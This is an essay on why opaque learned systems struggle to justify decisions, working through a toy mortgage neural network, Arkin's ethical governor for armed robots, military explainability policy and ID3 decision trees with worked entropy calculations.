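# Opaque learned systems and the demand that machines justify their decisions

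## Learned systems, opacity and the kinds of reasons

Banks, hospitals and armies increasingly rely on learned systems, which are programs that get their behaviour from training on data instead of from hand-written rules. Many are neural networks, which compute an output through layers of weighted sums and can reach a decision without leaving a chain of reasons that a person could read. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and others have concluded that such systems should not make morally weighty decisions, and some have proposed decision trees or explicit rules in their place. Their objection concerns reasons, but "reason" has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

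Suppose a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because of a neural network's output, and she asks why. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) imagine a bank replying that the algorithm gave a "no", and they compare this to a parent's "Because I said so". The reply identifies a cause of the refusal but gives her no insight into it.

The other case is military. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes an object-identification system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard reviews the footage, he sees the mistake and no harm follows. If the same system is inside an armed robot that selects and engages targets on its own, the robot fires. The victim's family, the commander and perhaps a court then ask why.

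These people may not all want the same answer. Besold and Uckelman list several true answers to the question "Why is that car red?": it reflects light of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres, someone painted it red, and the dealer had no other colour. Whether an answer explains anything depends on who is asking and what they plan to do with it. The mortgage applicant may want to know what to change before she applies again, whereas a regulator wants to know whether the bank broke the law.

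### From input to decision

The simplest decision programs consist of rules that a person wrote, such as "if existing debt exceeds 40 per cent of income, refuse". MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing bacterial infections, used if-then rules of this form. To find out why such a program gave its output, a reader looks for the rule whose conditions the case met.

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in a decision. For example, a tree might test whether an applicant's income is above £30,000 and, if it is, whether her debt is below £20,000, refusing her if it isn't. A person can read the path to each decision from top to bottom. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) gives the tree as its example of an interpretable decision rule, one where we understand how it gets from observations to a response. A program can also derive the tests from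 past data, so a tree can be both learned and readable.

A neural network works differently, and a toy version with two inputs and three weights is enough to show how. Let the inputs be income and debt, both in tens of thousands of pounds. One intermediate unit, h, takes a weighted sum of the two and replaces any negative result with zero. The last weight then turns h into a score:

h = max(0, 0.5 × income − 1 × debt)

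score = 2 × h

The bank lends if the score is 1 or more. An applicant with an income of £50,000 and a debt of £22,000 has h = 2.5 − 2.2 = 0.3 and a score of 0.6, so the bank refuses her.

The effect of the 0.5 weight on income depends on the other weights and on the applicant, so the weight alone does not show whether income counts in an applicant's favour, or by how much. Changing the three weights to 1, −2 and 1 leaves every possible applicant's score the same, because doubling the weights into h and halving the weight out of it cancel each other. If only the last weight were changed, to −2, the positive weight on income would pull scores down. The effect also varies between applicants. A rise of £10,000 in income would lift this applicant's score from 0.6 to 1.6 and get her the mortgage. The same rise would do nothing for someone with an income of £40,000 and a debt of £30,000, because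 the weighted sum is negative before and after.

No one chose these numbers by thinking about mortgages, either. *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma*, on the Blog of the APA, outlines the usual procedure. A training program runs examples through the network and measures the error with a cost function. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the cost, and adjusts all the weights accordingly, working back from the output (hence "back-propagation"). It repeats this many times. Suppose the bank's records show that a past applicant with the same income and debt repaid her loan, so her score should have been 1, not 0.6. With squared error as the cost and a step size of 0.001, one round of training raises the weight on income because doing so reduces the error. The weights become about 0.508, −0.996 and 2.0002,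 and her score rises to about 0.70.

The toy network is not opaque, though, because it has only three weights. Taking them together, anyone with a pencil can work out that the bank lends when income exceeds twice the debt by at least £10,000. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) puts current language and multimodal models at hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. The robot's inputs don't help either, because they are the brightness of pixels rather than incomes and debts.

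### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to decision. Wood and Rebera stress that a system may be understandable in principle and still opaque to a user who lacks the skill or the time. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on machine-learning algorithms distinguished three sources of opacity, and Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box* (2016) goes through them with examples.

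An algorithm can be opaque for three reasons. The first is secrecy. Google does not publish the details of its PageRank algorithm, partly to keep competitors from copying it and partly to keep websites from gaming it. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people could not read the source code if a company did publish it. The third is the scale and form of the computation, because mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions does not match the kind of reasoning that people can follow.

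The distinction matters because the remedies differ, which was Burrell's point, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes. Legislators can reduce secrecy by changing the law or appointing auditors, much as they do with medicines. Schools and specialist journalists can help with lack of skill. But neither disclosure nor education removes the opacity that comes from scale and form, which is the kind at issue in the objection to neural networks. Even if the bank published everything and the woman it refused were a machine-learning engineer, she could inspect every number and still not know why she was denied a mortgage. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), even a system's creators, with the code, the trained parameters and the datasets in front of them, find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine to form a decision.

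Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in practice, because they have too many weights and connections to examine and because developers may retrain a system within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing it. This is hard to deny. They also hold that such systems are opaque in principle, meaning that no human is in a position to understand core aspects of them. This is a much stronger claim, and it does not follow from the fact that people have not yet managed to interpret a network.

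*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that whoever picks the algorithm controls how much technical opacity there is, and that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones. It adds that claims about technical opacity "should not be taken at face value", since opacity can help a decision-maker escape accountability. Besold and Uckelman (2018) thought that choosing a readable method often meant a significant loss in performance. The size of that loss probably varies with the task, since a table of incomes and debts is very different from a video feed. On either view, a bank that cites opacity as a reason for not explaining a decision has to explain why it chose an opaque model.

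### Causal explanation, justification and operative reason

A causal explanation is an account of what produced a decision. A justification is an account of why the decision was right or permissible, whatever produced it. An operative reason is the consideration the decision-maker acted on. Philosophers of action make the same distinctions under other names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the terms explanatory, normative and motivating reasons, and gives "operative reason" as a synonym for "motivating reason".

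Its examples show that the justification, operative reason and causal explanation for a human action can differ. A tax on sugary drinks may reduce child obesity, which is a reason in favour of the tax. The government may nevertheless impose it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, so its operative reason differs from the justification. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity, which is his operative reason. His jealousy is part of the causal explanation, and he has no justification.

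In different versions of the refused mortgage case, a person can have any one of these kinds of reason without the other two. Suppose an engineer reruns the network, changing one input at a time, and discovers that a typing error had turned a debt of £2,200 into £22,000. She now has a causal explanation of the refusal, but the error does not justify it. Nor did anyone at the bank act on the belief that the applicant owed too much, because no one looked at the file.

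Suppose instead that the figures were correct, that nobody can reconstruct how the network reached its output, and that the applicant had lost her job that morning and could not have met the repayments. There is a justification for refusing her, though the bank did not know about it and the network had no input for it. Philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls perspectivists would resist this conclusion, because they hold that a person's reasons depend on what she knows or believes. Objectivists, who hold that only the facts count, would accept it.

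For the operative reason, put a loan officer in the network's place. She refuses because the applicant, she believes, defaulted on an earlier loan, and she says so sincerely. There was no default. A clerk had merged the files of two people with the same name. The officer's reason does not justify the refusal, and she cannot say what produced it, since that story begins with a clerk's mistake of which she knows nothing. (Her belief is of course one of the causes. Operative reasons usually do figure in the causal story, which is one reason why people confuse the two.)

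*The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which is about reason-giving in law, treats an explanation as one part of a justification. That suits a court, where a judge's published reasons have to both explain and justify the decision. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) separates the two, so that a justification gives the reasons a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. The mortgage cases favour this separation, as does an example in *Mathematical decisions and non-causal elements of explainable AI* (2019), where an algorithm rejects a woman called Nora on the basis of five measurable features. The explanation consists of the correlations between those features and the outcome. The institution may still disagree, and the explanation itself is the ground of its complaint, because it holds that Nora's dignity bears on the decision and that no one can measure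 dignity.

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished a justification, which aims to show that an act was right, from an excuse, which admits that it was wrong and pleads ignorance or accident. If the armed robot kills an unarmed person, a commander who sent it out after careful tests may have a good excuse. The victim's family could accept that excuse and still say, correctly, that no one has justified the killing.

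Whether the robot itself had an operative reason is disputed. Wood and Rebera deny that machines decide, choose or act; in their view, machines only "execute processes". Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. They start from the premise that we use these systems because they work so well for us. If Wood and Rebera are right, anyone who asks for the robot's operative reason is asking for something that does not exist, and more transparency could not supply it.

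### Accounts that come after the decision

Most answers to "why?" come after the decision. Such an answer is a post-hoc explanation if something other than the deciding process constructs it. The term is not a criticism, since a post-hoc explanation can be true, as the engineer's discovery of the typing error was. The bank might also train a small decision tree to imitate the network and show the applicant the path that matches her case. Besold and Uckelman mention this among several techniques that produce a more comprehensible stand-in for the model, and they note that such techniques usually trade fidelity to the original for comprehensibility.

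Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation matches what produced the decision. An explanation can agree with the outcomes without being faithful. Suppose the network in effect sorts applicants by postcode, in a town where rich and poor live apart. A decision tree that tests only income might reproduce the network's output for 97 applicants in 100 while citing income, which the network never used. Besold and Uckelman hold that a practical explanation must be relevant to the question, let the hearer act in a more informed way, and at least approximate the truth, though it need not be strictly true. The last condition matters in the postcode case because a woman who trusts the tree could find a better-paid job, apply again from the same address and be refused again.

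A rationalisation is a post-hoc justification that someone presents as the operative reason when it was not. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant because he dislikes her accent. He then finds a debt ratio in her file slightly above the bank's guideline and writes that down as his reason. The ratio might justify the refusal, but it was not why he refused her, though he may have come to believe it was. Besold and Uckelman observe that many people are good at constructing such accounts, especially for spontaneous decisions, and that we do not generally accept them as adequate explanations.

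The demand that a machine be able to justify its decisions could mean that its makers should be able to trace what produced an output, that somebody should be able to defend the output as right, or that the machine should act on considerations and report them faithfully. A bank or an army using the machine might meet one of these requirements but not the others. Which of them do critics of neural networks have in mind?

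## Arkin's objection to neural networks in armed robots

Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an armed robot in which a single set of written rules had to determine whether the robot fired, justify that decision, and let the robot report which rules had applied. The rules could justify the decision because they came from the laws of war.

The US Army Research Office funded the project, which ran for about three years from 2006. Arkin published the design in 2007 as a Georgia Tech technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior: Embedding Ethics in a Hybrid Deliberative/Reactive Robot Architecture*. In his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he set out to show that intelligent robots could behave more ethically on the battlefield than people currently do. One of his reasons concerns self-defence. Soldiers who kill civilians often plead that they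 feared for their own lives. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan point out in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009) that a robot needs no such plea, because its designers can make it rank civilian lives above its own survival.

At the end of the project, Arkin told the Army in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009) that he had aimed to give a robot an artificial conscience, with accountability built in from the start. In an interview with Weng, *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), he called the system a prototype to prove a concept and said that nobody could yet capture all the laws of war in a program.

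### When the robot may fire

The robot's rules come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The laws of war are the international rules on armed conflict, including the Geneva Conventions, and they apply on every mission. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders about when, where and against whom its forces may use force on a given mission. Arkin's design turns each relevant rule into a constraint, a logical condition that is true or false of the situation. A constraint is either a prohibition, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, or an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. The laws of war supply prohibitions, while the rules of engagement supply the obligations and some further prohibitions, such as a ban on firing outside the mission area.

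The ethical governor is the component that applies these constraints. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the weapon itself, and its name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe speeds. When the robot proposes to use lethal force, the governor runs a test with four conditions:

permission to fire = target identified AND no prohibition true AND at least one obligation true AND acceptable strike found

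A single true prohibition blocks the shot, however many obligations favour it. If no prohibition or obligation applies, the third condition fails and the robot does not fire. The design in effect bans lethal action by default, and only a specific order can lift the ban. This is stricter than the rule for soldiers, who may often lawfully shoot an enemy combatant without such an order. Arkin and colleagues say outright that permissibility alone is inadequate. Their reason concerns responsibility, since a robot that fires only when an obligation requires it always acts on an obligation that one person wrote and another accepted.

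The fourth condition deals with proportionality, the legal requirement that expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military gain. The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and searches the positions from which the robot could release it. It discards any position that would break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and damage from each of the others, and keeps the one with the least. It then looks up whether that much damage is acceptable given the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. Arkin told Weng that a human assigns this rating. If the damage is too great, the governor tries a less powerful weapon, and if it runs out of weapons, the robot does not fire.

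### A funeral in a cemetery

In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. Arkin's laboratory rebuilt the event as a simulation and ran a 2009 prototype of the governor on it.

A drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs flies a set route over an area with two "kill zones", where the rules of engagement allow it to attack. One zone contains a cemetery, where the drone detects a gathering of enemy soldiers and identifies them with confidence. Its control program proposes an attack because, for the demonstration, the programmers had set it to attack every enemy it identified.

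The governor now turns the data from the sensors and the mission plan into a list of plain statements. The target is inside a kill zone, for instance, and it is close to a cultural landmark. It then retrieves the active constraints and checks them against the list, prohibitions first. One of them is true whenever the target is identified and lies near a cultural landmark. Both parts hold, so the governor blocks the attack before it gets as far as choosing a weapon, and it passes the reason to the robot's planning system. Put together, the information from the run looks like this:

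| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Attack the gathering |
| Statements taken as true | Target in kill zone; target identified; target near a cultural landmark; target is a gathering of troops |
| Constraint that blocked the action | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Origin of the constraint | Laws of war |
| Explanation attached to it | The law protects cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
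| Outcome | Attack suppressed; planning system informed of the reason |

From this, an investigator can see what produced the decision and which law it was based on. She can also work out that without the statement about the landmark, this prohibition would have been false and the governor would have gone on to the next test. With the bank's neural network, she would have had to rerun the program with altered inputs and guess at the pattern.

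But a record is less satisfying when someone has died. In another simulation, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, a block of flats on another and a stationary taxi nearby. An obligation requires it to engage convoys. The governor finds a bomb release point that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it lets the drone fire.

The taxi driver's family could follow every step of that decision back to a table that allows a low level of civilian harm for a target this important. Arkin's team made up the table's values for the demonstration. The governor contains no reason why that much harm is acceptable, so a person would have to defend the table. The trace fully explains what caused the strike, from the governor's inputs onwards, but it justifies the strike only if the rules are good.

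### The operator's signature

Another component, the responsibility advisor, deals with the people who have to defend the rules. Before a mission, it checks the operator's identity and the date of her last training. She picks a mission that a commander has already approved, and the advisor shows her each obligation in plain language, one at a time, with related cases from the news. She has to accept every obligation. The advisor then shows her any prohibitions that have changed since her training, and she types her name to take responsibility for the mission.

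Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor on two missions, with an experimenter playing an untrained user. One was the funeral. The other came from video of an Apache helicopter crew who fired on three insurgents, wounded one of them and were then instructed to kill him. In both cases the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions, but the team still had to test whether operators who read them obey the law more often. Ticked boxes may not show that an operator has considered the rules, since people often accept software licences without reading them.

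The advisor also handles overrides. An operator can stop a shot at once without explanation, but two people must separately authorise the robot to fire against the governor's judgement. The operator must also read and acknowledge each rule she is about to break, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues say it may be wiser to leave out the override that allows firing, so that the system can err only by not firing.

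They express the logic as an exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

final permission = governor's permission XOR operator's override

So an override turns a "no" into a "yes" and a "yes" into a "no", which is dangerous if the formula is used by itself. Suppose that the governor permits a shot and the operator overrides it. An ambulance then drives up, and the governor withdraws its permission too. The override is still on, so exactly one input is true and the robot may fire. The two-person requirement ought to catch this, but a robot programmed with the formula alone would shoot because the operator had overridden the shot and the governor had withdrawn permission. An advantage of explicit rules is that a programmer can find such a fault on paper, without a test flight and before anyone gets hurt.

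### Why Arkin left neural networks out

Neural networks that sort moral cases already existed when Arkin was designing his robot (the philosopher Marcello Guarini had described one in 2006), but he chose to use rules. Arkin and colleagues wrote in 2009 that they did not advocate "subsymbolic machine learning", which includes neural networks, for any of the ethical components. In 2017 Arkin told Weng why. He praised deontic logic, a formal logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions, because a system that uses it can explain its reasoning to a person. Deep learning and other neural networks may produce good results, he said, but they offer "no explanatory capability to humans after the decision has been made".

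Arkin had a separate worry about learning, which people sometimes confuse with his complaint about explanation. His team kept machine learning out of the military design because they feared that a robot would start to generalise about its targets in the field. That objection applies to a system that keeps changing while it is armed. It has much less force against a network that engineers train, test and then freeze before the mission, so that its weights no longer change. Such a network can still misjudge a scene unlike anything in its training data. The complaint about explanation applies equally to frozen and changing networks, but it allows some kinds of adaptation. Arkin's design includes a component modelled on guilt, which makes the robot less willing to fire after a strike has done more damage than it predicted. He accepted this component because people can inspect the changes.

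Laid out in full, the argument about explanation has three premises:

1. Somebody must be able to justify a decision to kill after the event.
2. Only a reconstruction of the reasoning that actually led to the decision will do as a justification.
3. A neural network cannot supply such a reconstruction.

It follows that a neural network should not make decisions to kill.

Arkin's work offers plenty of support for the first premise. Arkin and colleagues require the system to give "reasonable explanations for its actions regarding lethality, including refusals to act". They want to be able to trace any war crime to the people responsible for it. Refusals matter because they think a robot should refuse an unlawful order, and a commander whose robot declines to protect his soldiers will want to know why. In Arkin's survey on armed robots, 59 per cent of respondents agreed that an autonomous robot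 should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical.

Tracing who is responsible for a robot differs from tracing its reasoning. A commander could sign for a neural network just as she signs for a list of constraints. Arkin and colleagues respond with an argument from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who held that it is unjust to blame operators for machines whose behaviour they cannot predict or control. The argument has some force against an untested network. But after 10,000 trials, engineers may know very well how often a network errs, and in what conditions, without knowing how it reaches any one answer, which is roughly the position commanders are in with the soldiers they rely on.

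In the interview, Arkin goes straight from the value of an explanation to the network's inability to give one, skipping the second premise, which links the two. I think that premise is the weakest of the three.

Suppose a robot run by a neural network shoots a sniper who is firing into a hospital ward. Investigators can show from the footage that the killing was lawful and necessary, which justifies it without reconstructing anything inside the robot. But they cannot rule out that the network responded to the man's clothing and will shoot the next person who dresses like him. A reconstruction therefore matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to send the robot out again, or trying to find the fault after a wrongful killing, but these uses don't make it part of every justification. Some philosophers would defend the premise differently, by holding that a killing must be done for the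 right reasons and that machines cannot act for reasons at all.

The third premise is a claim about technology that Arkin stated in 2017 without arguing for it. Whether it still holds depends on how well researchers can now work out what happens inside a neural network.

Even if all three premises are true, the robot could still use neural networks. The governor is added at the end of the chain and works the same way whatever proposes the shot. A neural network could steer the drone and suggest targets, while the governor applied the written constraints to determine whether the drone was allowed to fire. But the record would be incomplete, because the governor examines only the lethal actions that reach it. If the network never proposes to engage a gunman who is killing civilians, the governor has nothing to check or log, even though Arkin wanted the system to explain this sort of refusal.

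### What the governor takes as given

A more serious difficulty lies in the list of statements. The governor reasons from a description of the cemetery, not from direct observation.

In the design, the robot's perception system gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a certainty score. Before the mission, people set a certainty threshold for each class. If the score is below the threshold, the robot may not fire, though it can manoeuvre for a better view. Once the score passes the threshold, the system adds "target identified" to the list as true, and the constraints use it like any other fact. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification amid the confusion of battle was a major assumption, but they expected technology to make it possible eventually.

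Neural networks have done more than any other technology since then to improve machine recognition. Suppose the armed robot that mistakes an unarmed man for a threat uses a neural network and is fitted with the governor. The network classifies him as a combatant with a certainty of 0.95, above the threshold of 0.9. He is inside the kill zone, no hospital or mosque is near, and an obligation requires the robot to engage armed enemies, so every test favours firing. Investigators later get a record of a lawful attack on a combatant. The only error, the classification, appears in that record as a statement with a certainty value and no explanation.

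A high threshold also does not guarantee that such cases are rare. Suppose a drone films 1,000 groups of people, 10 of which are enemy units. Its network recognises 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 990, which is about 10 groups. The governor then receives 19 groups as identified enemies, and roughly half of them are civilians. Unless another constraint applies, the records for all 19 will look alike.

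Arkin could answer that seeing and deciding are separate tasks. Whether a man is holding a rifle is a question of fact. Engineers can test a network on thousands of labeled images, and an investigator can check the stored footage. A soldier who says "I saw a rifle" cannot explain how his visual system recognized it either, and no court asks him to. On this view, the moral decision is what to do about a man with a rifle, and rules that people can read still govern that decision.

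This is a reasonable division of labour, but it means Arkin can no longer hold his second premise in its general form. If tested reliability is good enough for the judgement that a man is a combatant, on which his life depends, someone who favours neural networks will ask why it isn't good enough for the rest of the decision. The best reply is probably that engineers cannot measure a network's error rate on proportionality in the same way. They can check whether an object was a rifle, but they have no agreed list of how many civilian deaths each target is worth.

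Arkin's design leaves some of the judgment to perception, outside the governor. His rules protect anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Raised hands are visible, but it takes interpretation to decide that a man who has dropped his weapon and is crawling towards a doorway has given up the fight. In this design, a person or a machine makes that difficult decision during perception, before the governor applies its constraints.

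Arkin's other safeguard is to limit the robots to narrow tasks. He told Weng that armies should use them for jobs such as clearing a building or countering snipers in high-intensity wars between states, but not in counter-insurgency, where fighters and civilians mix. Fewer of the flagged groups would be innocent in places with few civilians. The restriction would also exclude much of what the demonstrations covered, since the Taliban funeral and the Apache video both come from counter-insurgency.

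### Explainability in military policy

Governments and humanitarian organisations have since taken up parts of Arkin's demand. In 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence. The traceability principle requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and that its methods, data sources and documentation be open to audit. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, applies the five principles to weapons. It also requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

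The case for such requirements is partly practical. An engineer who understands why a system misfired can repair it, and a commander who knows what a system responds to can keep it away from places where it will go wrong. Explanations can also reveal that a network got the right answers in testing by relying on something irrelevant, such as the background of the photographs.

The philosopher Nathan Wood is more doubtful. In his 2024 paper "Explainable AI in the military domain" he argues that explainability is irrelevant to many autonomous weapons because they contain no artificial intelligence. (Land mines, for example, kill without a human decision at the time.) Most of the military systems that do contain it, he says, are simple enough to explain easily. For the opaque ones, he thinks explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters. They help the weapon's users less, and may even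 lead them to trust it too much. Wood doesn't oppose explainable systems, but he thinks their benefits are overstated and would rather put the effort into how people and machines work together.

Wood is surely right about the operator in the middle of an engagement, who has seconds to act and no time to study why the screen shows a red box. But Arkin's first premise is about what happens afterwards, when an investigator who arrives a week later does have time. Her work is much closer to the troubleshooter's than to the operator's, so Wood's argument does little to weaken the demand for a later account. His claim that most military AI is simple is also the part of his argument most likely to become outdated, as armies adopt larger models.

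States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 in a United Nations group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under the eleven guiding principles they endorsed in 2019, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. None of the principles requires a weapon's decisions to be explainable. More recent drafts have centred on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group works by consensus, and its mandate leads up to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

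These texts are closer to Arkin's responsibility advisor than to his objection to neural networks. They call for people who understand the system in general and are accountable for its use, and a well-documented, well-tested network could satisfy them. But after a particular killing, its operators might still be unable to tell the victim's family what the network had responded to.

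## What a decision tree shows and what it leaves out

Like those operators, a bank may be unable to tell a person what its system responded to. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky use such a bank to argue for learned systems that people can inspect. They imagine a rejected mortgage applicant who sues the bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because its system isn't given an applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling. Ten more people then apply. A separate panel of human judges considers them equally qualified, but the system accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

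Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may be nearly impossible to find out why this happens, or even how, if the system is a complicated neural network or a genetic algorithm, which evolves a program through variation and selection. A decision tree is much easier to inspect. An auditor who reads one might discover that it uses address information to mark down people who were born in very poor areas or used to live there.

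Their wider argument starts from the jobs such systems take over. They say that designing a robot arm that avoids crushing people is no more morally fraught than designing a flame-retardant sofa, but that a program doing a loan officer's work inherits the requirements society places on loan officers. One requirement is that somebody can find out why an application failed. Another is predictability, which they explain through *stare decisis*, the legal principle that judges follow precedent whenever possible. Precedent lets people who sign contracts know how courts will enforce them, though an engineer used to improving technology may wonder why anyone would tie the future to the past. A couple saving for a deposit need similar predictability from a bank.

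Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't mention ID3, a particular algorithm for learning trees, though summaries often present their argument as a defence of it. They also don't claim that every bank must use trees, and they limit the demand for predictability. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had to give up predicting its individual moves, though they had good grounds to expect that those moves would lead towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect the same to be true of any future system that works safely across many domains. Their case for readable methods is therefore limited to narrow jobs such as lending.

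### How ID3 builds a tree

ID3 is a good algorithm for testing that case because a person can carry it out by hand. The computer scientist Ross Quinlan described it in a 1986 article. It builds a tree from past examples, at each step picking the question whose answer removes the most uncertainty about the outcome.

Entropy measures the uncertainty. If the bank approved a fraction p of a group of applicants, the group's entropy in bits is

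H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A group with equal numbers of approvals and refusals has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin toss. A group in which everyone got the same answer has an entropy of 0. The information gain of a question is the entropy of the whole group minus the average entropy of the subgroups that the answers create, with each subgroup weighted by its size:

gain = H(group) − Σ (size of subgroup ÷ size of group) × H(subgroup)

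In an invented example, a bank's loan officers approved five of ten applicants. The bank recorded whether each applicant grew up in Hill, a prosperous district, or Harbour, a poor one, and whether their income was above £30,000.

| District | Income above £30,000 | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Hill | No | 2 | 1 |
| Harbour | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| Harbour | No | 2 | 0 |

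The officers approved four of the five applicants from Hill and one of the five from Harbour. Each district has an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the gain from asking about district is

1 − (0.5 × 0.722 + 0.5 × 0.722) = 0.278 bits

The question about income separates six higher earners, four of whom got approval (entropy 0.918), from four lower earners, one of whom did (entropy 0.811). Its gain is

1 − (0.6 × 0.918 + 0.4 × 0.811) = 0.125 bits

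District removes more than twice as much uncertainty, so ID3 puts it at the top of the tree. The algorithm then repeats the calculation within each branch, using the remaining questions. It stops splitting a group when everyone in it has the same outcome or when no questions are left. In the second case, the group's majority outcome becomes the decision.

Within each district, only income is left to split on. In Harbour, the officers refused two of the three higher earners and both lower earners, so both branches end in refusal. In Hill, they approved all the higher earners and one of the two lower earners. If the district's majority settles that tie, both branches end in approval. The finished tree then approves everyone from Hill and refuses everyone from Harbour, which matches eight of the officers' ten decisions.

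### What the path leaves open

An auditor in the discrimination case would need about a minute with this tree. She would see that the bank was telling the truth, since race appears nowhere in it, and that the first test is where the applicant grew up. If she knew from a census that most people in Harbour are black, she would understand how a system that isn't given an applicant's race can still turn black applicants away.

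The applicant sees less than the auditor if she gets only her own path. For a woman from Harbour who earns £50,000, it reads "grew up in Harbour; income above £30,000; refuse". This describes the computation accurately, but it might lead her to think that her income contributed to the refusal. No income would have got her the mortgage, and she can only discover that by looking at the neighbouring branch.

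Neither woman can learn from the tree whether the bank may use district. District came first because it predicted the officers' decisions, and the calculation doesn't include their reasons. The gain is 0.278 bits whether the officers looked down on people from Harbour or Harbour's main employer had closed and its residents really were losing their jobs. It would still be 0.278 bits if all ten decisions were reversed. The tree gives a complete causal explanation of the refusal, starting from the applicant's data. To justify the refusal, the bank would need evidence that people from Harbour repay less often, and an argument that, even with that evidence, it may hold an applicant's childhood address against her.

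Readable rules at least let people apply what they already know. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often, but only because they got more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, it would have taken that treatment away from them. A doctor who reads a rule saying that asthma lowers risk can see the danger immediately, even though the data contain no sign of it.

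### Trees that are hard to read

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could take its inputs and parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation needed for a prediction. The tree for Hill and Harbour easily meets this standard. But a tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path has 2²⁰ endings, or more than a million. An applicant could still follow her own 20 questions, but an auditor checking how the bank treats people from Harbour would have a vast number of paths to compare.

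For this reason Lipton distinguishes the effort of following one prediction from the size of the whole model. He denies that decision trees are intrinsically interpretable and says a deep one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The three-weight mortgage network supports his point, since it reduces to a single rule about income and debt.

Trees can also be unstable, meaning that a small change in the data produces a very different tree. If the officers in the example had approved one more of the higher earners from Harbour, the gain from district would fall to 0.125 bits and the gain from income would rise to 0.256. ID3 would then put income first instead of district, and the finished tree would approve every higher earner and refuse every lower earner, wherever they grew up. Ten records are very few, but even in a large dataset two questions can be nearly tied, and the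 choice between them affects everything below it in the tree.

If a bank publishes its decision tree, applicants can work out the answer in advance, but only until the bank trains a new one. A neural network with frozen weights will also normally give the same application the same answer every time, and the bank could let people try out applications on its website. How far customers can rely on a lender's past behaviour therefore depends mostly on how often it changes its system. This weakens the appeal to precedent as an argument for trees. The better argument is that people can inspect them.

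The usual remedy for instability removes that advantage. A random forest consists of hundreds of trees, each trained on a random sample of the records with a random choice of questions, and the trees vote on the outcome. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Both methods usually predict better than a single tree. But if 310 trees out of 500 vote to refuse a woman a mortgage, she has 310 paths to read, many with different questions, and no single path accounts for the refusal. A bank that truthfully says it uses decision trees could therefore be as hard to question as one that uses a neural network.

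### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants courts, hospitals and lenders to use models that people can understand directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to the common practice of keeping an opaque model, or "black box", and building a second model to explain it.

"Explanations must be wrong," she writes. An explanation that matched the original model completely would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation used alongside a black box must therefore differ from it somewhere. If the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the people who receive them can't tell which ones.

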